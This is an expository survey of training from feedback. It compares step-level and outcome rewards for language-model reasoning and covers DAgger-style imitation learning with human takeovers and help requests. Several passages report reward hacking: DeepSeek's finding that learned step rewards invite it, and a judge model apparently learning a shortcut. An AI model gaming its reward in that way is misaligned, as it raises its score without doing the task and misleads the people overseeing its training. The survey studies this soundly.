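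Adding up rewards can destroy information. For example, the first reward might show how close a guess is to a target, and the second might cancel the first unless the guess is very close. A learner that sees both rewards can follow the first one towards the target, but one that sees only the total gets zero for almost every guess and has to search blindly. This is consistent with the positive result because these tasks have enormous coverability. A simple reward formula can make up for poor coverage when the learner sees each step's reward, but the total may hide the information the learner needs.

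### Outcomes that forget early steps

Another lower bound concerns how long the effect of a step remains visible. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers factory lines as well as AI reasoning, and asks how many final outcomes it takes to detect that something went wrong at a particular step. Let x be the size of the difference between the good and bad cases immediately after that step, measured by a statistic called the χ²-divergence. Emadi assumes that each later step leaves at most a share η of this difference, with η below 1. If k steps remain, a test with a total error probability of ε needs at least

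n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (x ηᵏ)

outcomes, provided that xηᵏ is at most 1. With x = 0.1 and η = 0.9, a million outcomes can reveal a mistake up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, they reach back only about 32 steps.

On the hidden path, η equals the learner's chance of making the right choice at a later step. With x = 0.1 and 10,000 outcomes, a learner that guesses can detect effects about 10 steps back, while one that is right 99% of the time can detect them about 690 steps back. The limit therefore depends on the policy as well as the task, and it moves further back as the learner improves.

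The theorem compares two cases that differ at one step and behave identically afterwards. It covers only tests based solely on final outcomes, but a learner can normally see the intermediate states too, and Jia and colleagues' regression relies on them. Emadi places his setting outside theirs because coverage in his setting gets exponentially worse as H grows.

More importantly, the bound is about detecting a step's effect, not about regret. At η = 0.9 and x = 0.1, a step 110 steps from the end can change the probability of success by at most about 0.05 percentage points. In a recoverable task, such a step is unimportant because the learner usually gets back on track. On the hidden path, the right first choice barely helps a learner that will guess the rest, but a learner that knows the rest can't succeed without it. Outcomes under the current policy look much the same in both tasks.

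Checking a sequence partway through shortens the distance over which the effect must persist. If the overseer says after step 10 whether the learner is still on the hidden path, the learner can search each half separately, and the maximum number of attempts falls from 1,048,576 to 2,048. Checks after steps 5, 10 and 15 reduce it to 128. Emadi proves that even spacing is best when η is the same at every step, because the longest unchecked stretch determines the worst case. But the number of checks must grow almost in proportion to H to keep the number of samples from growing exponentially.

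Emadi's simulations on artificial chains with a known η match the predicted decay. His language-model experiments tested other predictions, so they don't establish how quickly outcomes lose information about steps in real reasoning.

### Early experiments with a single loss

Researchers in language processing had faced these difficulties years earlier in bandit structured prediction, where a system produces one output for each input and receives only the loss for that output. It is not given the correct answer or the loss for any other output. The name comes from the problem of choosing between slot machines, where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine he plays.

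Sharaf and Daumé (2017), in *Structured Prediction via Learning to Search under Bandit Feedback*, tested such systems on labelling parts of speech, dependency parsing and finding noun phrases. Each system started with a policy trained on other data, which came from Twitter for the first two tasks, and was then trained further on newspaper text. One method, the version of LOLS for this setting, used a score for a single finished output per input. With their own method, BLS, the user also crossed out the wrong decisions. The table gives accuracy over the whole course of learning, as a percentage of words for the first two tasks and an F-score for the third.

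| Method | Feedback | Parts of speech | Parsing | Noun phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | None | 47.2 | 44.2 | 74.7 |
| LOLS | One loss per sentence | 2.3 | 18.6 | 31.8 |
| BLS | One loss and a mark for each decision | 86.6 | 56.0 | 90.0 |
| DAgger | The correct action at each step | 96.5 | 90.6 | 95.3 |

When LOLS received only a single loss for each sentence, it made the starting policy much worse on all three tasks. On part-of-speech tagging it did worse than random guessing, which Sharaf and Daumé put at about 14%. Each word has 45 possible tags. If LOLS tries one at random and the sentence has a loss of 2, it estimates a loss of 90 (2 × 45) for that tag and 0 for the other 44. Each of these estimates is far from the truth. The sentence's loss also includes unrelated mistakes on other words.

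BLS uses the user's marks to learn how much loss each kind of decision typically causes, then estimates the loss for the tags it didn't try. Sharaf and Daumé conclude that the marks appear to be necessary for good results. However, their comparison changes both the feedback and the estimation method, so it doesn't show how well a better estimator could do with the single loss. They leave open whether a system could drop the marks without needing far more data.

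*Residual Loss Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and colleagues, 2018) learns to predict a loss for each step from the total alone. In the paper's example, a system tags a five-word phrase and tries out a new tag on one word. Its predicted losses for the other four words add up to 1. The observed total is 2, so it assigns the remaining 1 to the word with the new tag and updates its predictions. As in Jia and colleagues' regression, the predictions for the steps have to account for the total.

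The method has a guarantee like the one for LOLS if the algorithm that decides which actions to try is no-regret. In the reported experiments, it outperformed three standard reinforcement learning algorithms across four control tasks and three language tasks. This suggests that part of the earlier failure came from the noisy cost estimates and not from the feedback itself. For the language tasks, the method also assumes a reference policy to improve on, so the learner doesn't have to find its first good outputs by blind search. That policy may already have learned from labelled examples.

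## Do step-by-step scores beat final judgments in language models?

Sharaf and Daumé's systems learned much more when users crossed out the wrong decisions as well as scoring the whole sentence. Developers of language models have tried something similar by scoring mathematical solutions line by line. They call this process supervision, but the term covers both step labels and step-level values, meaning the chance of reaching the right answer from each step.

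Labels and values can disagree about the same step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The table shows a solution similar to the model's, with an added opening line and invented probabilities.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of a right answer, before and after |
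|---|---|---|
| "We need the number of masks for two days." | Yes | 60%, 60% |
| "He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day." | Yes | 60%, 90% |
| "There are 2 days in a day, so he uses 6 × 2 = 12." | No | 90%, 100% |

Step labels reward the opening line because it is correct and penalise the last line because it contains nonsense. A score based on the change in value gives the opening line no credit, since it makes no progress toward the answer, but rewards the last line for ending in the right number.

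Either kind of feedback can train a process reward model, which predicts a score for each step of a new solution. An outcome reward model predicts only whether the final answer is right. Developers use either model to choose the best of several answers or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that checking the steps so far can overlook where an unfinished solution may lead.

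### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues compared step-by-step supervision with final-answer supervision on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often people found at least one wrong step.

One version of the model learned from final answers alone. It started with five worked examples in its prompt, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right answer, and repeated the process. Another version learned to imitate the human-written solutions in the training set. In the test, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a reward model chose the final answer.

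| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Cloning human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Cloning human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Cloning human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

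The cloned model was only slightly better at reaching the right answer, even though people had written hundreds of tokens per problem for it to copy. But its right answers depended on wrong reasoning much less often. The figures for flawed reasoning are rough, because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would fall to 7.9% if a flaw counted only when both raters saw it, and rise to 31.7% if one rater was enough.

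Most of this evidence is about demonstrations. Only the last row uses step labels, which people provided for 1,560 solutions by marking the first major mistake. These labels reduced each kind of error by less than one percentage point compared with the row above.

The difference may be small because the outcome reward model had already learned to check steps. Its scores for individual steps agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a wrong step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. When they used the outcome reward model's scores as the reward instead of checking only the final answer, flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that this may depend on the subject, since wrong reasoning rarely produces a right answer in mathematics.

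### Human labels on harder problems

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more step labels for MATH, a set of competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, all written by one model based on GPT-4. The researchers trained a process reward model to predict these labels. They scored each solution by multiplying the reward model's probabilities that each step was correct, then chose the solution with the highest score. They did not further train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment tests how well reward models choose among solutions.

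The process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem. An outcome reward model trained on about ten times as many solutions did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

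These reward models differed in their training solutions as well as their labels, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. The large process reward model replaced the human raters. Some small reward models learned from its step labels up to the first mistake, some from its judgment of whether all the steps were correct, and some from a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every amount of data tested. The overall judgment worked better than the answer check, which accepts correct answers reached through wrong reasoning.

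For a correct solution, step labels provide no more information than a verdict on the whole solution. For an incorrect ten-step solution, they also locate the first mistake, which provides up to 3.3 bits of information, while the verdict provides at most 1 bit. Most attempts at hard problems fail, so another failing verdict gives the reward model little new information. Lightman and colleagues believe that Uesato and colleagues found no clear improvement in final answers from step labels because their study had too few of them.

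The human labels also partly measured progress. Raters marked a correct step as positive if it moved towards the solution and as neutral if it didn't. Counting neutral steps as bad instead of good lowered the score only from 78.2% to 77.4%, so the distinction mattered little for choosing among finished solutions. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) raises the open question of whether process supervision will work as well in fields such as medicine and law, where steps are less clear-cut.

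### Labels from roll-outs

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human raters with roll-outs, as in learning to search. A model finishes the solution several times from each step, and a program checks the answers. A "hard" label marks the step as good if any roll-out reaches the correct answer, and a "soft" label gives the share that do. Both labels therefore estimate a step's potential to lead to a correct answer, although developers often treat them as showing whether the step itself is correct.

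The hard labels were 86% accurate with four roll-outs, measured against 160 steps that the researchers had labelled by hand. More roll-outs made them less accurate, probably because the model then had more chances to recover from a wrong step by luck. For example, if the model recovers from a mistake 10% of the time, the mistake gets a good label 34% of the time with four roll-outs and 57% of the time with eight.

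The labels still improved reinforcement learning. Rewarding every step raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH and from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. Using an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3% and 81.8%.

Wang and colleagues' automatic labels also worked better than Lightman and colleagues' human labels for choosing among smaller open models' solutions to MATH problems. There were four times as many automatic labels, and they covered solutions by similar models, while the human labels covered solutions by a GPT-4 model. As with corrections, accurate feedback may be less useful if it concerns another model's states.

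Their method needs roll-outs from every step of every training solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this work by using binary search to find the first mistake. In a 16-step solution, about four checks can find the point after which roll-outs stop succeeding. The search can go wrong if a roll-out recovers from the mistake by luck.

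### Why values can mislead

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that process reward models with automatic labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%, especially when used as rewards in reinforcement learning. One possible problem is that many of them reward each step with its value, meaning the chance of solving the problem from that point. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem and restates the question ten times, which leaves that chance unchanged. It would receive 6 points in total if each step were rewarded with its value, but none if each were rewarded with the change in value.

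Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy is a valid reward for steps. Let g be the policy that finishes the sequence and Aᵍ its advantage function. The performance difference lemma holds for any two policies, so for a learner π

Σₕ 𝔼[ Aᵍ(sₕ, aₕ) ] = J(π) − J(g),  h = 1, …, H

where the average is over the learner's own trajectories. J(g) doesn't depend on what the learner does. The policy with the highest total advantage therefore also has the highest total reward, even if g itself is poor.

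In practice, the learner has only estimates of the advantages. Suppose their root-mean-square error is ε on the training data, and no policy visits any state-action pair more than C times as often as the data does. If the learner finds the best policy under the estimated advantages, that policy's reward is at most 2H√C × ε below that of the true best policy.

The same guarantee doesn't hold for values. In an example adapted from the paper's proof, a learner chooses method A or B and then finishes the solution well or badly. Method A earns 6 points with a good finish and 0 with a bad one, while method B earns 4 and 3. The policy g always chooses A and finishes badly, so J(g) = 0.

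| Learner's choices | True reward | Total of g's values | Total of g's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then a good finish | 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 |
| B, then a good finish | 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

A learner that maximises total value chooses B and loses 2 points of true reward, because total value counts part of the later reward twice. The 3 points for choosing B already include the reward for a bad finish, and the learner then receives the full value of a good finish as well. The advantage of a good finish, by contrast, includes only the extra point.

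The result applies to a learner that maximises the total over the whole sequence. A learner that looks only at the next step would choose B even when scored by advantages, because B is the better start if g finishes the solution. Jia and colleagues' theorem shows which policy is best under these rewards, but not how quickly a learner will find it.

### Whose progress to measure

Setlur and colleagues define progress as the advantage of a step under a separate "prover" policy, and show that the choice of prover strongly affects learning. They add progress to the ordinary final reward. If Q is the learner's own step-level value, the effective reward for a step is

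Q + α × Aᵍ

where g is now the prover and α sets the weight of progress.

If the learner is its own prover, this adds nothing useful. The reward becomes Q + α(Q − V), or (1 + α)Q − αV, where V is the learner's average value in that state. V is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting αV doesn't change the average update. On average, the learner updates in the same direction as it would from final rewards alone.

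A very strong prover doesn't help much either. If it can solve the problem after any step, every step has an advantage near zero until the learner submits a wrong answer, so the scores amount to a judgment of the final answer. A very weak prover fails after nearly every step, so its scores don't separate good steps from bad ones.

One way to make a moderately stronger prover is to let the learner try K times and keep a right answer if it finds one. If the learner succeeds with probability p on each try, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For example, if the learner succeeds 20% of the time after a helpful step and 5% after a useless one, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8ᴷ after the helpful step and 1 − 0.95ᴷ after the useless one.

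| Attempts (K) | Success after the helpful step | Success after the useless step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 4 | 59% | 19% | 40 points |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 49 points |
| 100 | 100% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

Setlur and colleagues also found in experiments that provers with K above 1, but not too large, worked best. A prover can be weaker than the learner, as long as it distinguishes the learner's steps and broadly agrees with the learner about which ones help. LOLS used a similar idea by combining the expert's roll-outs with the learner's.

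Progress can also guide a search through partial solutions. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 55% to 50%, while a step in another partial solution raises it from 25% to 45%. A search based only on the current chance of success ranks the first solution higher despite its bad step. Giving some weight to progress can keep the second as a candidate, which helps when the search can keep only a few candidates and the best approach isn't yet clear.

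Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict progress and tested them with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 6% over an outcome reward model and reached the same accuracy with five to six times fewer samples. Searching with progress scores was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome reward model, and used 1.5 to 5 times less computation. The search comparison changes both the scores and the search method, so the reinforcement learning results are better evidence for using progress as feedback.

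### Why DeepSeek chose final outcomes

A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained largely by reinforcement learning. Its first version, R1-Zero, learned without demonstrations of reasoning after pretraining. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a program rewarded R1-Zero for right answers and for following a required format, with no learned reward model.

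DeepSeek's researchers had tried process reward models early in the project and given up on them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises their reasons:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. For example, when a model makes a guess, tests it and drops it, the wrong guess may be a useful step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- The researchers found that learned step rewards inevitably lead to reward hacking, in which the learner raises its score without doing the task better.
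- The reward model needs retraining, which complicates the whole process.

*Math-Shepherd*'s results support the last point. Before reinforcement learning, choosing the Mistral model's answers by step scores gave 37.3% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After reinforcement learning, choosing answers with the same reward model gave 41.1%, below the majority vote's 42.3%. Wang and colleagues think the reward model was no longer good enough to judge the improved model.

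A model can still learn which steps help from final outcomes if it makes enough attempts. DeepSeek used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25. A simple version of GRPO subtracts that average from each answer's reward, so every token in a right answer scores +0.75 and every token in a wrong one scores −0.25. A good step in a wrong answer is penalized, but steps that appear more often in right answers gain on average. If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

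*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that final rewards leave models free to make mistakes and correct them. This is a good argument against penalising every incorrect step, but a weaker one against rewarding progress. If a mistake lowers the chance of success from 60% to 20% and a correction restores it, the penalty for the mistake and the reward for the correction cancel out.

DeepSeek trained the final version of R1 with more than final checks. It first used thousands of example solutions, and later added learned preference rewards to make the model more helpful and harmless. R1's success shows that strong reasoning doesn't require process reward models, but they could still help. Cheng, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with step scores, final checks, or both. It averaged 53.3 over five benchmarks with both, and about 48.3 with either alone. Nearly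 all of the difference came from one benchmark, where the model scored 82.5 with both and 60 with either alone.

In mid-2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide* still presented final checks as sufficient for mathematics and code, but possibly not for subjective tasks such as creative writing. On-policy distillation, another form of step-level feedback, is also still in use. The guide bases its advice on DeepSeek's published method, which is weak evidence about newer models whose developers haven't described their training.

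### Learning to judge steps from final outcomes

The 2022 outcome reward model learned to check steps, which suggested that final judgments alone might be enough to train a model to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea into a method called TIPS. A judge model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward depends only on that final prediction, but GRPO applies the reward to everything the judge wrote, including the reasoning and the step labels.

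The judges were trained on 3,200 solutions and tested on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. The F1 score balances performance on flawed and correct solutions.

| Judge | Feedback used to train it as a judge | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Math-Shepherd* labels | Roll-outs | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Lightman and colleagues' labels | Human step labels | 56.5 |
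| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Roll-outs and a stronger model's labels | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Final outcomes | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

The judges use different base models, so the clearest evidence is the rise from 60.3 to 85.2 for the same model. To check whether a judge improves simply by getting better at mathematics, the researchers also trained a related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to solve problems. Its F1 score fell slightly, from 63.8 to 62.8, while TIPS raised it to 77.7.

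TIPS training improved the judge's ability to find mistakes much more than its ability to choose answers. When picking one of eight solutions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking chose a right answer 73.3% of the time after training, compared with 72.8% before. Fan and colleagues tested judges of finished work and did not use the step labels to train a model that solves problems. Their results therefore show that final outcomes can produce good step labels, but not that those labels make a better reward.

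### When the effect disappears

Fan and colleagues explain the method with a bound on how much the judge's written reasoning must reveal about which steps are correct:

information about the steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to the judge's errors − uncertainty left when all the step labels are known

For example, suppose the judge starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, meaning it has no idea whether an answer is right. If its final predictions are wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If predictions based on perfect step labels would still be wrong 5% of the time, the third term is about 0.29 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.24 bits about the steps.

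This doesn't guarantee that the judge can find the mistake, since writing only that something in the solution is wrong already provides some information about the steps. The bound is more useful for showing when there is little reason to expect the method to work.

One such case is when the judge can predict the outcome without examining the steps. Another is when training fails to make its final predictions accurate. The judge must also be able to check a solution in writing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find mistakes peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suspect it learned a shortcut. They suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the judge's responses start getting shorter.

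Training raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's F1 score by 13.9 points when the model could write out its reasoning before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it had to give them immediately.

The effect is also weaker when correct steps don't guarantee success. On AgentProcessBench, where judges look for the first error in an agent's work, TIPS improved average accuracy by 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models, but one model got worse on one of the four sets of tasks. A wrong answer in a mathematical solution usually means that some step is wrong, whereas an agent can take only correct actions and still fail because it never looked up a fact it needed.

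## How much feedback can overseers give, and what can replace it?

People labeled about 800,000 steps to train Lightman and colleagues' process reward model. DAgger can also require 80,000 expert answers for a thousand runs of an 80-turn coding agent. These answers are hard to give because the expert has to say what to do in a position that the agent's mistakes created, usually without seeing what the suggested action would have led to.

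### Why people find corrections difficult

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, asked ten students to teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student trained one version of the robot by giving 60 demonstrations with a game controller. They trained the other version by giving 20 demonstrations, then watching half-speed videos of 40 of the robot's own attempts and using a mouse to show how it should have moved. The robots that learned only from demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those that learned partly from corrections about 40%.

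Much of the difference may come from how the students gave corrections. Five of them later steered the robot and then tried to reproduce their own movements with the mouse. The correlation between the original and reproduced movements was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending or retracting the arm. The states the learner reached probably mattered too, since some called for backing up or turning sharply, which the demonstrations never required.

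When the expert was simulated and had no such trouble, corrections beat demonstrations on 100 random grid mazes if the learner was a simple linear model. They did equally well if the learner could represent the expert. This fits the results on cloning. But Laskey and colleagues prove that corrections can keep a learner that starts badly from recovering, even with unlimited data.

In their example, a run has three steps and the learner can only go always left or always right. The expert chooses left at the start, but a quarter of the time chance sends it right anyway. It then chooses left twice on the left branch, or right twice on the right branch. "Always left" is the better policy, averaging 0.5 disagreements with the expert per run against 1 for "always right". Suppose the learner starts from a single demonstration in which chance sent the expert right. The demonstration contains one left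 and two rights, so the learner goes always right. The expert then gives the same three answers on every later run, and the learner never changes. With ten starting demonstrations, the chance of the learner getting stuck this way falls to about 1 in 2,400. DAgger's guarantee still holds when the learner is stuck, because "always right" is the best policy on the states the learner visited.

### Letting the expert take over

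A driver can't tell whether she has turned the wheel far enough if it doesn't steer the car. If control switches at random between her and the learner, as in DAgger's mixed runs, the car seems to respond late and she may overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the human decide who drives. The learner drives until she judges the situation unsafe, at which point she takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only her actions during the takeover become training data.

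Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars to steer around. In simulation, it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the expert's share of the driving fell. They then had each policy drive a real car for about a kilometre with simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the policy trained by behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times. They warn that this is too little driving for firm statistical conclusions.

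The takeovers also show what the driver considers dangerous. The learner was a group of networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks' outputs differed each time the driver took control. They used the average difference over the last quarter of takeovers as a warning threshold. In simulation, the final policy collided 12 times less often when it started in states below the threshold than in similar states above it.

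With HG-DAgger, the expert doesn't have to label states where the learner is doing well, but she still has to watch throughout and notice danger quickly enough to act. DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover HG-DAgger or Lauffer and colleagues' takeovers by a stronger model.

### Letting the learner ask for help

An expert can stop watching if the learner asks for help when it needs it. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two tests to decide when the learner should ask. The novelty test trains several policies on random resamples of the expert's data and measures how much their actions differ in the current state. The risk test estimates the chance that the learner will fail from that state. The learner asks for help if either number is too high. A familiar state can still be risky, as when a robot is about to lower a ring over a peg.

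The human sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of steps. The method uses two tests, novelty and risk, and sets the threshold for each so that only 1% of past states exceed it. Because each test has its own 1%, requests can reach nearly twice the budget. In the peg task, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The human keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to her own and the estimated risk is below the median, which makes takeovers longer but less frequent.

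The table gives results for the simulated peg task. The counts are averages over successful training runs, and the last column shows how often the trained robot succeeded without help. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier methods that request human help when they predict that the learner's action will differ from the human's.

| Method | Takeovers per run | Human actions per run | Success without help |
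|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, with extra demonstrations | – | – | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best robot, and removing either test lowered its success rate to 49%. But it needed more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger. Whether it saved effort depends on how much extra time each takeover adds. If that is L steps, the human spends 0.88L + 43.6 steps per run with ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 with HG-DAgger, so ThriftyDAgger takes less of her time once L exceeds about 38. This calculation leaves out the time an HG-DAgger supervisor spends watching.

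That time matters more when one person supervises several robots. Hoque and colleagues had ten people each oversee three simulated robots and play a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for both LazyDAgger and HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger also took fewer human actions than HG-DAgger this time, 179 against 198. People found 33 pairs in the card game under ThriftyDAgger and 21 under LazyDAgger. Under HG-DAgger they couldn't play because they had to watch the robots.

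Hoque and colleagues support their rule with experiments rather than a regret bound. Both tests rely on the learner's own estimates, so a learner that is confidently wrong may not request help. *Physical AI* makes the general point that fewer interventions can reduce cost, but withholding needed help can make a robot less safe.

### A query rule with a guarantee

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves bounds on both regret and the number of questions the learner asks the expert. The learner asks only when the expert's earlier answers leave doubt about which action the expert would recommend, and it doesn't estimate danger.

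With two actions, left and right, let f(s) be the probability that the expert says "left" in state s minus the probability that it says "right". Suppose the learner's current estimate of f(s) is 0.4. If every model that fits the expert's earlier answers gives a value between 0.2 and 0.6, "left" is the more likely answer under all of them, and the learner goes left without querying the expert. If the values range from −0.1 to 0.9, "right" is more likely under some models, so the learner queries the expert.

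The guarantee depends on the expert's margin, the gap in probability between its most likely answer and the next. The learner aims to match a noiseless version of the expert, which always gives the most likely answer. Suppose the margin is at least m in every state that this noiseless expert would visit, and let F be the set of candidate models for each step. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the totals over any number of runs are

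regret ≤ H² log|F| / m²

queries ≤ d × H² log|F| / m²

where d, the eluder dimension, is roughly the longest series of states in which each new state can still surprise a learner that knows the answers for all the earlier ones. For linear models, d is about the number of parameters.

Apart from logarithmic factors, total regret and the total number of queries don't grow with the number of runs, so average regret and the share of states that need an answer go to zero. But the saving can take a long time to appear. With H = 20, |F| = 1,000, d = 10 and m = 0.5, the query bound is about 110,000. DAgger makes 20 queries per run, so it would take about 5,500 runs to make that many.

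Sekhari and colleagues need the expert to favor one action by a clear margin only in ordinary situations, so the expert may be unsure in strange ones. A human driver, for example, can usually say what to do on an ordinary road, but perhaps not in an emergency that better driving would have avoided. In a pole-balancing test, their method performed as well as methods that query everywhere, while asking significantly fewer questions. But they also show that for some sets of √N models, any learner that asks fewer than √N questions in N decisions can make about √N more mistakes than the best model would.

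### What a correction may cost

Asking fewer questions is one way to save effort, but each answer may be worth the effort it takes. Li and Zhang let C be the effort one correction takes relative to one action in a demonstration. They expect C to be at least 1, since an expert already doing the task supplies the next action with little extra effort.

Suppose the overseer can afford B demonstrated actions. That buys B/H demonstrations, for a regret of about R × H log|Π|/B by the log-loss bound. Alternatively, it buys B/C corrections. With Li and Zhang's method of correcting one random state per run, the bound is μ × C × H log|Π|/B. Corrections therefore have the better guarantee when

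C < R/μ

In the recoverable twenty-step task, R/μ is 20, so a correction is worthwhile even if it takes the expert 19 times as much effort as demonstrating an action. In the version where the learner cannot recover, R/μ is 1, and corrections have no advantage at any level of effort the researchers consider realistic. The comparison counts only the expert's effort, not the learner's runs.

An overseer can combine demonstrations with corrections. Li and Zhang's Warm-Stagger first uses demonstrations to rule out every policy that contradicts them, then collects corrections while running the remaining policies. They prove that this is not much worse than using either source alone, and describe a task where it is far better.

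In that task, the expert drives along the edge of a cliff, and any wrong move sends the car over. Occasionally, the car ends up on a safe slope by chance. A wrong move there leads to a rest area, where a driver who doesn't know the way out stays until the end. The expert never enters the rest area, so demonstrations don't show how to leave it. A learner that has only corrections keeps falling off the cliff before it can explore anything else. But demonstrations can teach it to drive along the edge, and a few corrections can then teach it to leave the rest area.

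With S states in total, demonstrations alone can leave regret proportional to H even after a number of demonstrations proportional to S, and corrections alone can leave regret proportional to H even after a number of corrections proportional to H × S. Combining the two reaches zero regret with about S/H demonstrations and a constant number of corrections. In a simulation with 100-step runs, the combination did much better than either source at the same total cost when the demonstrations totalled 800 steps. When they totalled only 200 steps, the learner still had to explore the edge for itself.

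On four simulated robots, a suitable mixture of corrections and demonstrated actions did better overall than either alone, when each correction used twice as much of the feedback budget as a demonstrated action. The best share of demonstrations varied, and an overseer can't use the theory to choose it in advance.

### Practice instead of a live expert

A learner can also practise by itself, so the expert only has to supply demonstrations. Whether this works depends on what the learner can represent and what the demonstrations cover. If Π contains a clean expert, cloning may already be enough. If it doesn't, but the demonstrations include the kinds of states the learner will visit, the learner can find out by practising which of its possible mistakes lead away from the expert's results. If the learner reaches states unlike those demonstrated, practice helps only if the learner can get back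 to familiar states or recognise a good outcome. Otherwise someone still has to tell it what to do there.

Practice has a guarantee of its own. Let F now be a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true reward r. Then

J(e) − J(π) = 𝔼ₑ[Σₕ r] − 𝔼_π[Σₕ r] ≤ max over f in F of ( 𝔼ₑ[Σₕ f] − 𝔼_π[Σₕ f] )

where the averages are over the runs of the expert e and the learner π. The right-hand side needs only recordings of the expert and the learner's own attempts. If no candidate separates the two by more than 0.05 per step in a 20-step task, the learner's regret is at most 1, and its errors can't compound beyond that. The learner never has to know the expert's action in a state that only the learner reached. The difficulty is in choosing F. A small set may leave out the true reward, while a large one can pick up accidental features of the demonstrations.

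Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, use this argument, which they credit to a 2021 paper led by Gokul Swamy, one of SAILOR's own authors. SAILOR trains a reward model to distinguish the expert's states from the learner's, and a world model to predict what an action will lead to. It then acts as follows:

1. A clone of the expert proposes the next eight steps.
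2. SAILOR tries many small changes to this plan in the world model.
3. The reward model scores each predicted state by how much it resembles the expert's, and another network estimates what will follow the eighth step.
4. SAILOR repeats the search around the best plans, carries out the first action and plans again.

The clone also periodically learns to copy the plans that the search found. This is a DAgger update in which the search replaces the human expert in labeling the states the learner reached.

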